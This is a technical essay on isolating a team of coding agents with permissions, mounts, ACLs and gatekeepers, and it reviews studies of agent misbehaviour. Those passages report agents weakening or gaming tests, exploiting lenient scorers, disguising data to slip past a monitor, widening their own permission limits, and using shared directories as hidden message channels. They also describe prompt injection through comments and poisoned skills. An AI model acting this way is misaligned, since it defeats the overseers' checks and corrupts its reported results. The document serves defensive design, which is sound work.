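Code and notes can contain text meant to control an agent. A comment might tell the reader to skip a test or send a file elsewhere, and a language model may follow it because instructions and data both reach the model as text. This is called prompt injection. It can happen even if B2 isn't malicious, because B2 may have copied the comment from a website and nobody has reviewed the files in its private area.

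*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmful code spreads through a library of skills. An agent searches the library for entries that fit its task, writes a new skill modelled on them and stores it. If one of the entries contains harmful code, the agent may write the same code into the new skill. Across six models and 153 programming tasks, agents stored a new harmful skill in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks.

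To explain when such copies multiply, Wu and colleagues use the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes:

ρ = c × q × φ

The factor *q* is the average number of times that agents retrieve an infected entry in one round, *c* is the probability that an agent copies the harmful part of an entry it retrieves, and φ is the fraction of new skills that survive when the library replaces some of its contents. The number of infected entries grows on average if ρ is above 1, and the infection dies out if ρ is below 1.

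Suppose agents retrieve each infected entry 5 times a round and copy the harmful part 30% of the time, and 80% of new skills survive. Then ρ = 0.3 × 5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and 10 infected entries become 12 after one round and about 25 after five. If restricting reads cuts retrievals from 5 to 3 a round, ρ falls to 0.72, and the 10 infected entries fall to about 2 after five rounds.

The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting what will happen. Wu and colleagues removed the original harmful entries after the first round and measured how the share of tasks that produced a copy changed over five more rounds:

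| Model | Predicted ρ | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Gemma4 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 |

The formula predicted growth for all six models, but only two showed any. Wu and colleagues describe the predictions as roughly ten times too high, although the ratio in their figures ranges from 1.5 to 12. They explain that infected entries compete for the few places in each list of search results, while the formula measures each entry alone. Part of the gap also comes from how they measured growth. Qwen3 started with copies in about 35% of tasks, so that share could not have grown by a factor of more than about 1.24 per round without passing 100%.

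Deleting the original entries did not always stop the infection. With Qwen3, the rate rose to 68% by the fifth round after the removal, because the agents' own copies were still in the library. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the original entries more often than any other model, but its searches never returned its own infected copies in later rounds, and the infection almost disappeared.

If lineages cannot read each other's skills, an infected skill in /lineage/B can reach only the four agents in B, not all twelve. That lowers *q*, but B3 can still copy the skill from B2. Wu and colleagues propose a stricter rule that quarantines new skills, so no agent can retrieve them until a trusted curator has signed them. This prevents unapproved copies from spreading, but not a harmful entry that the curator approves by mistake. It also places a heavy burden on a lineage, because successors could not use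 any new skill until the curator had reviewed it.

A simpler defence was adding an instruction that told agents to distrust suspicious content in retrieved skills, which reduced the rate to at most 6.7% in all the tests. But this depends on the model following the instruction, so it should supplement the permissions rather than replace them.

### Exposed secrets

A private area may contain secrets, such as an access token in a settings file or customer data that an agent saved while investigating a bug. The owner can later revoke A3's permission to read /lineage/B, but A3 may already have copied the token into its own notes. The owner then has to replace the token, but there is no equivalent remedy for copied customer data.

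Secrets can also end up in shared folders by accident, because operational data is easily mixed with material meant for sharing. CORAL's public folder, for example, holds saved session identifiers, which are not passwords, alongside the notes and skills. A design that allows any reading across lineages should keep credentials outside the private areas, in a store that releases each one only to the principal that needs it.

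### Two classical rules

Two security models from the 1970s each address one of these risks. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula designed theirs to stop secrets from leaking, and Kenneth Biba designed his to keep unreliable information from contaminating reliable information.

In the Bell–LaPadula model, a principal may not read information above its own security level ("no read up"). It also may not write to a lower level ("no write down"), since it could copy a secret into a file that others can open. Labels can include categories as well as levels, which suits lineages because they are separate but not ranked. Let each label be the set of lineages whose private information a principal or directory may hold. The rules are then:

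read if label(directory) ⊆ label(principal)
write if label(principal) ⊆ label(directory)

B2 and /lineage/B have the label {B}. The label of /shared and /system is the empty set, because they should hold no private information. The gatekeeper has the label {A, B, C}.

Biba's model reverses the directions. A principal may not read less trustworthy information or write to a more trustworthy place:

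read if trust(directory) ≥ trust(principal)
write if trust(principal) ≥ trust(directory)

Suppose /system has trust level 3, /shared and the gatekeeper have level 2, and the agents and their private areas have level 1.

| Action | Bell–LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| B2 reads /shared or /system | Allowed | Allowed |
| B2 writes to /lineage/B | Allowed | Allowed |
| A3 reads /lineage/B | Forbidden | Allowed |
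| A3 writes to /lineage/B | Forbidden | Allowed |
| B2 writes to /shared | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Gatekeeper reads /lineage/B | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Gatekeeper writes to /shared | Forbidden | Allowed |

All three lineages have the same Biba level, so levels alone do not separate them. The designer would have to add categories to Biba's labels too, or use a separate rule. Bell–LaPadula stops B2 from writing directly to /shared because B2 might reveal something private, while Biba stops it because B2's code might be faulty.

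Neither Bell–LaPadula nor Biba lets the gatekeeper both read B2's submission and write it to /shared. Bell–LaPadula forbids the write, and Biba forbids the read. Publishing therefore needs an explicit exception to each model, with a separate check for each. The gatekeeper should look for secrets in the submission because publishing moves it somewhere more open, and should test the code because publishing moves it somewhere more trusted.

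Biba also described a looser version, in which a principal may read less trustworthy information but its own trust level then drops to match. If A3 read a web page with trust level 0, it could no longer write even to /lineage/A, which would be impractical for most coding agents. A designer could instead record the least trustworthy source A3 has read and have the gatekeeper review A3's later submissions more strictly. A new session could start with a clean record only if it did not load notes from the old one.

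### Comparing the read policies

Several workable policies lie between fully open and fully closed private areas. The table shows how each one applies to A3 while B2 is working on the parser.

| Policy | What A3 can read | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everything in /lineage/B, at any time | A3 can avoid repeating work in progress | Errors, hostile text and secrets spread most easily |
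| After publication | B2's work once B2 has submitted it or the gatekeeper has accepted it | Others read work that someone has tested | Lineages may duplicate work in the meantime |
| Delayed | /lineage/B as it was some time ago | Each lineage has time to develop its own approach | A3 may copy a fault that B2 has since fixed |
| Summaries only | A report on B's work | A3 gets the findings without access to the files | The report may omit or distort something important |
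| On request | Specific files that the owner approves | Access has a stated purpose and leaves a record | Someone has to answer, and A3 has to know what to ask for |
| Auditor only | Nothing; a human or a monitoring program reads everything | Lineages stay independent under supervision | Agents learn nothing from each other's private work |

For most teams, the best default is to let agents read each other's work only after it is published. CORAL provides direct evidence for this, and there is no comparable evidence for opening unfinished work. The designer has to decide what counts as publication. In CORAL, an attempt became readable once the grader had scored it, even if it had failed. In the twelve-agent example, only accepted work reaches /shared, so a failed attempt would stay hidden in /lineage/B and another lineage might repeat it. An append-only log of submissions and their test results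 would make failures visible, provided the gatekeeper checks each entry for secrets first.

A3 might still start on the parser while B2 is rewriting it. B2 can prevent this by announcing the task without revealing any code.

A delay makes sense when the lineages are meant to explore different designs, as in an island model, but not for urgent repairs, where old information can be worse than none. Summaries are most useful when the writer has compared the lineages, as in PCE. They still carry a risk of prompt injection, because a summarizing agent can repeat or follow a hostile instruction. Requests suit rare cases, such as when A3 needs B's notes to fix a fault that affects both lineages. Any request involving sensitive files should require human approval, since an agent may believe the stated reason too readily.

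The policy can also differ by type of file. CORAL has separate settings for sharing attempts, notes and skills. In the example, the owner might let other agents read B's notes, delay access to its code and block access to its settings. To do this, the owner would first have to split /lineage/B into separate directories.

### Openness and human oversight

The strongest reason to open the private areas may be oversight rather than productivity. A team of agents can produce far more than its owner has time to read, as with the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues. If every agent can read every directory, any one of them might notice that another has weakened a test and report it. Anthropic's 45 agents reviewed each other's findings in this way, although a separate agent made the final decisions.

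People can inspect private work without giving other agents the same access. The matrix already lets the human owner and the gatekeeper read all three private areas. Other agents may also be poor supervisors, because agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues relied on a separate monitor to read the agents' full records and find cheating.

Open access can even make supervision harder. Some of the agents in that study tried to disguise training data to get it past the monitor. If such an agent could read the auditor's notes, it could learn what the auditor looks for. Wide access also creates more communication to supervise. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented how a place that several agents can read and write can become an unplanned message channel. If lineages A and B can read each other's private areas, each can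 leave messages in its own, even when they can't write to the same directory.

The reply does not fully answer the concern about volume, since an owner who is allowed to read everything may still read very little. A dedicated reviewing agent could help, preferably one that runs a different model and belongs to none of the lineages. It could read all five directories and append its findings to a log that only the human owner can read.

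## Choosing what goes in the read-only area and who may change it

A reviewing agent's instructions, the tests, the gatekeeper and the permission rules are only useful if the agents they constrain cannot change them. A file therefore belongs in the read-only area if changing it would alter the tests other agents must pass, the instructions they follow or the permissions they hold. A file that runs with someone else's authority also belongs there.

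In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) applies a narrower rule to an agent that improves itself. The agent may edit whatever it has a legitimate reason to change, except anything that would let it change its own grade. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) adds that such an agent must never control permission boundaries or audit logs. With twelve agents, the rule also has to cover files through which one agent could affect the others.

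| File | Why it qualifies | May agents read it? | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Every agent's work must pass them | Yes | Owner |
| Held-out tests and answers | They check work that agents could not fit to them | No | Owner |
| Grader (the program that scores work) | It sets the scores | Preferably not | Owner |
| Build scripts and continuous-integration files | They run under the gatekeeper's or owner's account | Yes | Owner, often from an agent's proposal |
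| Git hooks | They run under the account of whoever commits or pushes | Yes | Owner |
| Instruction files for all agents | Every agent follows them | Yes | Owner, by hand |
| Permission rules | They set what each agent may do | Yes, if they hold no credentials | Owner, by hand |

Held-out answers cannot go in /system, because every agent can read that directory. The example needs a sixth directory, /hidden, that only the gatekeeper and the owner can read.

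In this test, "other agents" has to mean agents outside the lineage. Otherwise the test would also apply to lineage A's notes, since they contain instructions for A5, and moving them to /system would stop the lineage from passing on what it learns.

Denying access by default is safer here too, so the owner should list the files that agents may change, not the ones they may not. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents, lists the editable files for each task and bars agents from changing anything else, including evaluation scripts and data-loading code.

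### Tests that agents need to write

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as expected for tasks that asked for new tests. A search for tampering found no added skip markers and no case where an agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. Making the whole test directory read-only would have blocked a lot of ordinary work.

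The owner can instead lock the existing tests in /system and let agents publish new ones to /shared along with their code. The gatekeeper runs both sets. When the project starts to rely on a new test, the owner copies it into /system.

### Files that run with someone else's authority

Some files take effect only when another person or program triggers them. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a set moment, such as before a commit. A continuous-integration file tells a server which checks to run when someone pushes code. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that these files, along with build scripts and editor settings, can run code when a developer commits, builds or opens the project. It advises treating files from an agent's session like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

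Hooks are easy to miss because they sit inside Git's own directory and don't appear in git diff, the usual command for reviewing changes. Putting the agent on a separate branch doesn't protect them. Docker calls its branch option a convenience, not a security boundary, because the agent can still access the whole repository.

Suppose B2 changes a build script in /lineage/B. The script cannot change /system when it runs under B2's account, but if the owner builds the project in that directory, it runs as the owner and can rewrite every test. The owner and the gatekeeper should therefore build with the scripts from /system and take only source files from the agent. The new parser still runs when the tests call it, so the gatekeeper needs a separate account for running tests, with no permission to write to /shared.

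### Instruction files

Many coding agents load project instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says that agents must not modify these files, or their own configuration or hooks, even if the user approves the change in the editor. The user has to edit them by hand. NVIDIA also warns that people who must approve many actions get used to approving them without looking.

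*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) is less strict. An agent cannot alter a skill it has loaded unless a human approves, and a log records the decision with fingerprints of the old and new contents. Someone then has to verify the new version before the next session. This approach could suit a skill that one lineage uses. NVIDIA's rule is the better default for instructions that all twelve agents follow, because one hasty approval would affect every agent.

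Editing these files by hand may not take the owner much time. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files in 846 of them. About 58% of these files had only one commit, meaning they were never revised after being added. The median continuous-integration file had seven commits. Part of the difference is due to age, since the median agent file was 4 months old and the median continuous-integration file was 17 months old. The median number of commits per month was 0.4 for agent files and 0.6 for continuous-integration files.

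Only 31 of the agent files (0.5%) declared any permissions, compared with 33% of the continuous-integration files. Madatha calls this result indicative rather than conclusive, because the program that looked for declarations was unreliable. A team may also set permissions outside these files.

Madatha's main finding is that 10.1% of the configuration files sampled were exact copies of files in other repositories, so a mistake in a popular template could reach many projects. But about 80% of the files behind that figure were continuous-integration files, so the figure does not measure how often people copy agent instructions. Madatha also found the sample by searching for repositories that had configuration files, and uses the results to argue for a tool proposed in the same paper.

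### Permission rules

An agent may widen its own permissions simply because that is the shortest way to finish a task. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, divide an agent's settings into three classes. Capability settings turn on tools or schedules. Scope settings determine where the agent may write and who may contact it. Gate settings control the checks. Under their rule, an agent may change only its capability settings.

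Tests of the rule used requests designed to make a model likely to change its limits. In one, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and the model usually opened its server to the local network. With no protection, the model saved a change to its limits in 25 of 72 cases. Because the requests were designed this way, that rate is not an estimate of how often such changes happen in ordinary use.

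A prompt that named the six protected settings stopped every change when the request used those names. When the request only described a goal, the model still changed its limits in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 36 without the prompt. A check in the tool that saves settings worked better. Two models tried to change the limits in 65 of 167 cases, and the check blocked every attempt.

The check covers only that tool, so an agent with a shell could get around it, as in OpenCode's plan mode, and turning on the shell counts as a permitted change of capability. The rules therefore have to be in a file that the agent's account cannot write to. *L3M* keeps them in a directory that the agent can neither read nor write to, and a human changes a permission by editing a file there and committing it.

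### Files that agents must not read

Making tests read-only stops agents from weakening them but not from tailoring code to them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the agents could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests reduced passes to almost zero but made agents worse at the original tasks. Read-only tests restored performance on the original tasks, but agents could still write code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected answers.

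Visible tests help honest agents too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) notes that they protect existing behaviour and show agents the names and conventions that later work depends on. A project therefore needs both visible and hidden tests.

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents can read the grader. When the task was to write a program that filters noisy signals, access to the grader raised the average score across three systems by 0.093 on the original test cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. One system improved by 0.066 on the new signals, while the other two each got worse by 0.020. With only three runs per setting, the small differences are uncertain. On a second task, with one fixed problem to solve, access changed the score by less than 1%. Hiding the grader probably matters most when the tests are a sample of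 many possible inputs, as they are for a parser.

Hiding a test is difficult because the account that runs it must be able to read it. If the tests run under B2's account, B2 can read them. The grader therefore needs its own account, either on the same machine or behind a remote service. Ai and colleagues use an isolated service where the benchmark allows it. An agent submits a program and receives its validity, its score and some summary figures.

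A remote service keeps the answers off the agents' machine, so a faulty permission there cannot expose them. A hidden directory is simpler to run, but it protects the answers only if the permissions are right. For example, Qu and colleagues describe CORAL's grader as hidden, but Ai and colleagues report that CORAL gives agents unrestricted tools and directs them to the grader's source code.

Another option is to bring in the answers after the agent has stopped. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, copies the marking scheme into the container only then. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* grades a throwaway copy of the agent's work, so the hidden tests never enter the agent's container. Both methods work well for a final grade but give B2 no feedback while it is working.

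A remote service can still leak information through its scores, since an agent can submit many slightly different programs and compare the results. The owner can limit the number of submissions, or keep a second score that agents never see, as Ganesan does for tasks with hidden data. Ganesan reports four incidents in which agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within one iteration. The submitted program runs while the grader is using the answers, so it should run in a separate process that cannot read them.

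### TLA-Verus

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that combines several of these protections. Its agents write proofs about designs for distributed software, and a program called Verus checks the proofs.

The system has three principals. The prover is an agent that writes proofs, the reviewer is a separate model session that starts without the prover's context, and the gatekeeper is a set of scripts with no model. Each runs under its own Linux account without administrator rights, and the accounts share no group. The gatekeeper owns the main repository, and the prover's account cannot open it.

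A proof reaches the main branch in five steps:

1. The prover works in its own clone, on a branch called dev, and runs Verus there for quick feedback.
2. It pushes dev through a small helper program, which passes the request to the gatekeeper. A Git hook accepts updates to dev but refuses to delete either branch or to change main without the gatekeeper's approval.
3. The prover requests the mechanical checks. These reject any change to the problem itself and any new statement that would make Verus accept a claim without proof.
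4. The prover requests a review, and the reviewer returns a verdict with a list of problems to fix.
5. The prover requests a merge. The gatekeeper updates main only if the latest commit has passed both the checks and the review, has never received a rejection, and has a consistent record of verdicts behind it.

The gatekeeper stores that record in a ledger of every check, review and merge. It signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry would leave a mismatch in the next. The prover can read the ledger to find out why a merge failed, but it cannot forge an approval because it cannot write to the ledger or read the signing key.

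The prover also needs to start the gatekeeper's programs, so the administrator lets it run only eight fixed commands under the gatekeeper's account, five for its tools and three for Git requests and logging. The reviewer does not have this permission.

In the twelve-agent example, B2 would take the prover's role and /shared would correspond to the main branch. Strelbytska and colleagues obtained proofs for 3,094 of 5,160 problems that a conventional program had translated, and for 492 of 500 that agents had translated. Agents can evidently do a lot of work behind such a boundary, but these results do not show whether it would withstand an attack.

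One case also shows a limit of read-only files. The prover claimed that a design could elect two leaders at once. The reviewer found that the first step of the prover's counterexample was impossible, and the prover then proved that the design could never elect two leaders. The proof was correct only because an error in the design prevented any group of two or more computers from electing a leader. Making the design read-only had preserved the error. Agents therefore need a way to report faults in files they cannot change, and someone has to check their reports.

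### Programs that find the wrong file

An agent can bypass a protected file by mistake, without changing it. When someone types a command without its full path, the shell searches a list of directories in order and runs the first match. Suppose B2 copies the program run-tests into /lineage/B/bin and removes the slow tests from the copy to save time. If that directory comes before /system/bin in the list, B3 will run B2's copy. B3 may then honestly report that every test passed, although the slow ones never ran.

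An attacker can do the same thing deliberately. NVIDIA gives the example of a malicious version of Python in the user's personal program directory. Libraries and configuration files have a similar problem, because many programs look for them in the working directory first.

A fixed lookup order prevents this. The agents' search list should start with /system/bin, and the gatekeeper's should contain only system directories. The gatekeeper should also call the test program by its full location. In TLA-Verus, only the administrator can change the directory that holds the gatekeeper's programs, and each of the eight commands starts with a clean environment, so the prover cannot pass in its own search list. For other files, *sudo L7* has its grader ignore any agent instructions, skills or hooks left in the workspace. It also treats the repository's Git configuration as untrusted and compares the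 grader's fingerprint with that of the released version.

B2 can still use its shortened copy for quick experiments by typing the full location.

### Agents that improve their own system code

The membership test is harder to apply when agents are meant to improve the system code. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core program, then runs the new version on later tasks. The owner chooses one of three modes. Light mode blocks all edits to the agent's repository. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent. Pro mode also allows edits to the protected files, subject to review.

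Before a commit, the system runs fixed checks, takes a fingerprint of the proposed changes and sends the changes to a panel of language models for approval. It then takes a second fingerprint and cancels the commit if the two differ, so the agent cannot get approval for one change and commit another. Sub-agents write in separate worktrees. Their parent agent checks which files they touched, including protected ones, and only the parent can commit. The emergency stop and the spending limit are outside the agent's control.

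The longest-running public deployment, Hope, had been operating for 161 days by August 6, 2026. It had made 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself and had 1,085 commits, 94% of them written by the agent. Reviewers had recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful changes got through. They followed one lineage with no comparison group, and they acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

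The review code is also in the repository that the agent edits. Hope's in-depth self-reviews kept failing because the material was too long for the model, so Hope rewrote the code that selects what goes into a review to prioritize the files most connected to the rest of the program. If that code had been locked, Hope would have had to wait for a human to make this useful repair. But the code also determines what the reviewers see, so a faulty version could leave out an important file. The selection code therefore belongs in the system area under the membership test.

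In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, the agent can propose changes to its prompts, tools and skills but cannot write to the core program that scores and approves those changes. A change may touch at most 12 files, must not noticeably reduce performance on either of two sets of tasks, and may raise costs by no more than half. A human reviews very large improvements, since they may be a sign of cheating.

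This strictness left more work for the operator. The agent tried only once to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the system rejected the attempt because of the cost. The operator wrote new search strategies by hand three times, and Ganesan says the operator's changes were decisive for several results. The experiment did not test a looser rule, so it cannot show whether the agent would have made those improvements itself.

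A reasonable compromise for the twelve agents is to decide who may change a file by what a bad change could damage. Each lineage can freely edit its own agent code in its private area. For build scripts and other shared tools, an agent can prepare a new version privately, and the owner can install it after the current gatekeeper has tested it. Only the owner should change the gatekeeper, the held-out tests and the permission rules, because a bad change there could disable the checks that would catch it. This slows improvements to the most sensitive code, but agents can still suggest them.

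When the owner tightens a rule, older results may no longer be valid. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that an archive can keep unsafe older versions because of their scores under looser rules. If the owner adds a stricter test, A1 to A4 should all take it before the owner chooses which one A5 will descend from.

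## Enforcing the split with file-system permissions and mounts

A rule that only the owner may change the tests has no effect unless something blocks writes by other agents. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, the kernel can block them in two ways. File permissions determine what each account may do with a file. Mounts determine which files a process can reach, so two agents can find different files at the same path.

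### Owners, groups and modes

Unix stores an owner, a group and nine permission bits with every file and directory. The first three bits apply to the owner, the next three to members of the group, and the last three to everyone else. The bits mean different things on files than on directories.

| Bit | On a file | On a directory |
|---|---|---|
| r (4) | Read the contents | List the names inside |
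| w (2) | Change the contents | Create, delete and rename entries |
| x (1) | Run it as a program | Reach the files inside by name |

Each digit of the mode is the sum of the numbers in one set. Mode 750 lets the owner read, write and enter a directory (4 + 2 + 1), lets the group read and enter it (4 + 1), and gives everyone else no access. The kernel uses only the first set that matches, so a file's owner gets the owner's bits even if the group's bits would allow more.

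In Unix, "owner" means the account that owns a file. The human owner of the project acts through root, the administrator's account, which ordinary permissions don't restrict.

The twelve-agent example needs 14 accounts besides root: one for each agent, one for the gatekeeper and one for running tests. All 14 belong to a group called project. Each agent also belongs to lin-a, lin-b or lin-c, and only the gatekeeper belongs to a group called gate.

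| Directory | Owner | Group | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| /system | root | project | 0750 |
| /shared | gatekeeper | project | 0750 |
| /hidden | root | gate | 0750 |
| /lineage | root | project | 0750 |
| /lineage/A | root | lin-a | 2770 |
| /lineage/B | root | lin-b | 2770 |
| /lineage/C | root | lin-c | 2770 |

The leading 2 is a setting called setgid, which affects new files. Root could create B2's account and directory with these commands:

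```
groupadd project
groupadd lin-b
useradd -m -g lin-b -G project b2
mkdir -p /lineage/B
chown root:lin-b /lineage/B
chmod 2770 /lineage/B
```

Suppose A3 tries to open /lineage/B/parser.c. The kernel checks each directory on the path. A3 can enter /lineage because it belongs to the project group. At /lineage/B, A3 is neither root nor a member of lin-b, so the permission bits for "others" apply. These grant no access, so the kernel refuses the request without checking the mode of parser.c. B2 can enter /lineage/B because it belongs to lin-b, and the mode of parser.c then determines what B2 can do with the file.

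This layout matches most of the access matrix, but the gatekeeper can't read /lineage/B as it should, because it isn't in lin-b. Adding it to that group would also let it write there, and opening the directory to everyone else would let in the other lineages. Three sets of permission bits (owner, group and other) are too few here, which is the usual reason for using access-control lists.

### When all agents share an account

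This layout does not separate the agents if all twelve run under one account, because the kernel then treats them as a single user. A3 and B2, for example, would have the same write access to /lineage/B.

SuCoder, a tool that runs coding agents under a separate Unix account, shows how easily a designer can overlook the need to give each agent its own account. The front page of its documentation advertises one account per agent, but its *Host Environment Setup Checklist* sets up a single account, coder, for all supported agents.

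That arrangement does protect the human from the agents. The human owns the configuration directory (mode 750) and the configuration file (mode 640). Both belong to the group coder, so agents can read the settings but not change them. The agents' skills are read-only in the same way. Agents work in a separate clone of each repository, on a branch made for the task. The human uses sudo to start programs as coder.

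SuCoder doesn't protect the agents from each other. Its account name is a setting, so a user could probably adapt it to several accounts. PyPI's *A barebone sandbox for agentic coding based on UNIX user* describes a similar tool with one command that creates an account for an agent and another that makes chosen folders appear in the agent's home directory. A script can easily create twelve accounts, so convenience is a weak reason for agents to share one.

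### Replacing a file without permission to write to it

Suppose root puts a speed test called bench.sh in /lineage/B and gives it mode 0644, so that only root can edit it. B2 can still replace it, because the name bench.sh is an entry in the directory and B2 can write to the directory. B2 can delete the entry and create a new file with the same name, and anyone who then runs bench.sh gets B2's version.

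Many editing programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one. An agent that uses such a program may replace a protected file by accident, without seeing an error.

If agents could write to the directory that contains /system, they could rename /system and create another directory in its place. Protecting a file therefore requires protecting every directory above it, up to the root of the file system.

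### What the sticky bit prevents

According to NetBSD's *sticky(7)*, a user who can write to a directory with the sticky bit set may remove or rename a file there only if the user owns the file or the directory, or is root. The bit is commonly set on /tmp, where every account can create files.

It doesn't stop edits. If B2's file is writable by its group, B3 can open it and erase the contents, leaving an empty file with the right name. The table shows what B3 can do to a file that B2 owns in /lineage/B:

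| Sticky bit on the directory | Mode of B2's file | B3 can edit it | B3 can delete or replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0640 | No | Yes |
| Off | 0660 | Yes | Yes |
| On | 0640 | No | No |
| On | 0660 | Yes | No |

Only the third combination protects B2's work from B3, and it also prevents a successor from editing the file. Subdirectories don't inherit the sticky bit, so it has to be set on each one. Root should own /lineage/B, because if B1 owned it, B1 could delete every file there despite the sticky bit.

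A clearer arrangement is to make /lineage/B writable only by root and create subdirectories inside it. Each agent gets a subdirectory that only it can write to and the rest of the lineage can read. Another subdirectory, with mode 2770, holds the files that the whole lineage edits. B5 can then copy unfinished work from B2's directory but cannot damage the original.

The nine permission bits can't restrict an agent to appending, so a notes file that agents should only add to needs another mechanism. On Linux, root can make a file append-only with `chattr +a`. Agents with write permission can then add to the end, but nobody can shorten, replace or delete the file until root removes the attribute.

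### Who can use a new file

When B2 creates a file, two things determine whether B3 can use it. The first is the file's group. Normally a new file gets the main group of the account that created it. In a directory with setgid on, it gets the directory's group instead, and new subdirectories get setgid as well. Setgid makes no difference while lin-b is B2's main group. But if the owner had given every agent a personal main group, B2's files would be closed to the rest of its lineage without setgid.

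The second is each process's umask, a number that removes permissions from the files the process creates. Most programs request mode 666 for a new text file. A umask of 022 removes write permission for the group and everyone else, leaving 644, so B3 can read the file but not edit it. A umask of 077 leaves 600, so B3 can't read or edit it. A umask of 007 leaves 660, so the whole lineage can read and edit it.

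A wrong umask may not cause trouble until a handover. Suppose A4 works for weeks with a umask of 077, and the owner then creates A5 to take over. A5 belongs to lin-a and can enter /lineage/A, but it cannot read anything A4 left there. The harness should set the umask before starting each agent, but this is only a default that the agent can change later.

Moving a file can also produce the wrong permissions. If B2 writes a file in its home directory and moves it into /lineage/B on the same disk, the file usually keeps its old group and mode. Copying creates a new file, which gets the directory's group.

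Changes to group membership have a delay too. A process keeps the group IDs it started with, so removing C4 from lin-c doesn't affect C4 processes that are already running, and the owner has to stop them.

### Owners can change permissions

A file's owner can change its mode at any time. B2 could give parser.c mode 666, which allows every account to read and write it. A3 still could not open the file, because A3 cannot enter /lineage/B, which root owns. The directory's permissions therefore have to block access, and an account that no agent controls should own the directory.

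B2 can also copy the file somewhere more open, such as /tmp. Giving each agent its own private /tmp closes the easiest route.

The matrix has a related mismatch in /shared, where it lets the gatekeeper create, modify and delete files but not grant access. On Unix, the gatekeeper can also grant access because it owns the directory and can change its mode. Putting /shared inside a root-owned directory that only root and the project group can enter limits the damage. A mistake by the gatekeeper could then expose the code to agents but not to other accounts on the machine.

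### What access-control lists add

An access-control list (ACL) holds permissions for additional named users and groups. One entry solves the gatekeeper's problem by letting the gatekeeper read and enter /lineage/B, while lin-b keeps full access and everyone else has none. An ACL can also let one agent read one directory, for example when access is granted on request.

Directories can have a second list, the default ACL. Adélie Linux's *man 5 acl* explains that it sets the initial permissions of whatever anyone creates inside. These commands use both lists:

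```
setfacl -m u:gatekeeper:rx /lineage/B
setfacl -d -m u::rwx,g::rwx,u:gatekeeper:rx,o::- /lineage/B
```

The second command also removes the umask problem, because the umask applies only when the directory has no default ACL, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual. Other agents still can't access a new file if the program creating it requests mode 600. An agent can also keep them out by later setting that mode on its own file, because changing the group bits changes the ACL's mask, which limits what named users and groups can do.

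These ACLs still have only read, write and execute permissions, so they can control who may write to a directory but cannot let a user create files there without also letting that user delete them. A newer design, RichACLs, supports the finer permissions of the network file system NFSv4. According to manpath.be's *RICHACL(7)*, a file system cannot use both kinds at once, and few Linux systems offer RichACLs.

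### The Andrew File System

OpenAFS is the open-source successor to the Andrew File System (AFS), a network file system developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. It has separate permissions for most of the operations that Unix combines under "write". OpenAFS's *The AFS ACL Permissions* lists seven rights, which correspond closely to the letters in the access matrix.

| AFS right | What it allows | Letter in the matrix |
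|---|---|---|
| l (lookup) | List names; needed before any other right works | Part of R |
| r (read) | Read files | R |
| i (insert) | Create files and subdirectories | C |
| w (write) | Change files and their Unix mode bits | M, including A |
| d (delete) | Delete files or move them elsewhere | D |
| a (administer) | Change the directory's ACL | G |
| k (lock) | Lock files | None |

Eight more letters, A to H, have no built-in meaning. A site can write programs that use them, so a designer could make one mean "publish" and have the gatekeeper's program check for it.

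AFS sets access rights on directories, not individual files, so moving a file changes who can use it, as OpenAFS's *Protecting Data in AFS* explains. If B2 moves its notes from a private directory to a public one, they become public. On Unix, the notes would keep their old mode.

AFS also combines a user's personal and group rights, whereas Unix uses only the first matching set of permission bits. An ACL holds about 20 entries, so twelve agents could each have their own, but one entry per lineage is easier to manage and leaves room for growth.

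A list can also contain negative entries, which take rights away. The owner might give the project group access to a directory and deny it to C1. But if the list also gives access to everyone, C1 can discard its login token and enter as an anonymous user.

### A folder for submissions

Agents need a place to submit finished work to the gatekeeper. Other agents should not be able to change a submission, and neither should its author once the gatekeeper starts checking it.

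Standard Unix permissions meet only part of this need. A directory with mode 1730 lets members of its group add files but not list them, and the sticky bit stops agent A3 from deleting agent B2's submission. But B2 owns its file and can rewrite it after the check.

In AFS, the owner can give different rights on a directory called /submit:

| Principal | Rights on /submit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve agents | l, i | See the names and add files |
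| Gatekeeper | l, r, d | Read submissions and remove them afterwards |

AFS users call this a dropbox. It also lets the agents learn a little about each other's work from file names. For example, A3 can't read a file called b2-parser-speedup, but it can see the name and choose another task.

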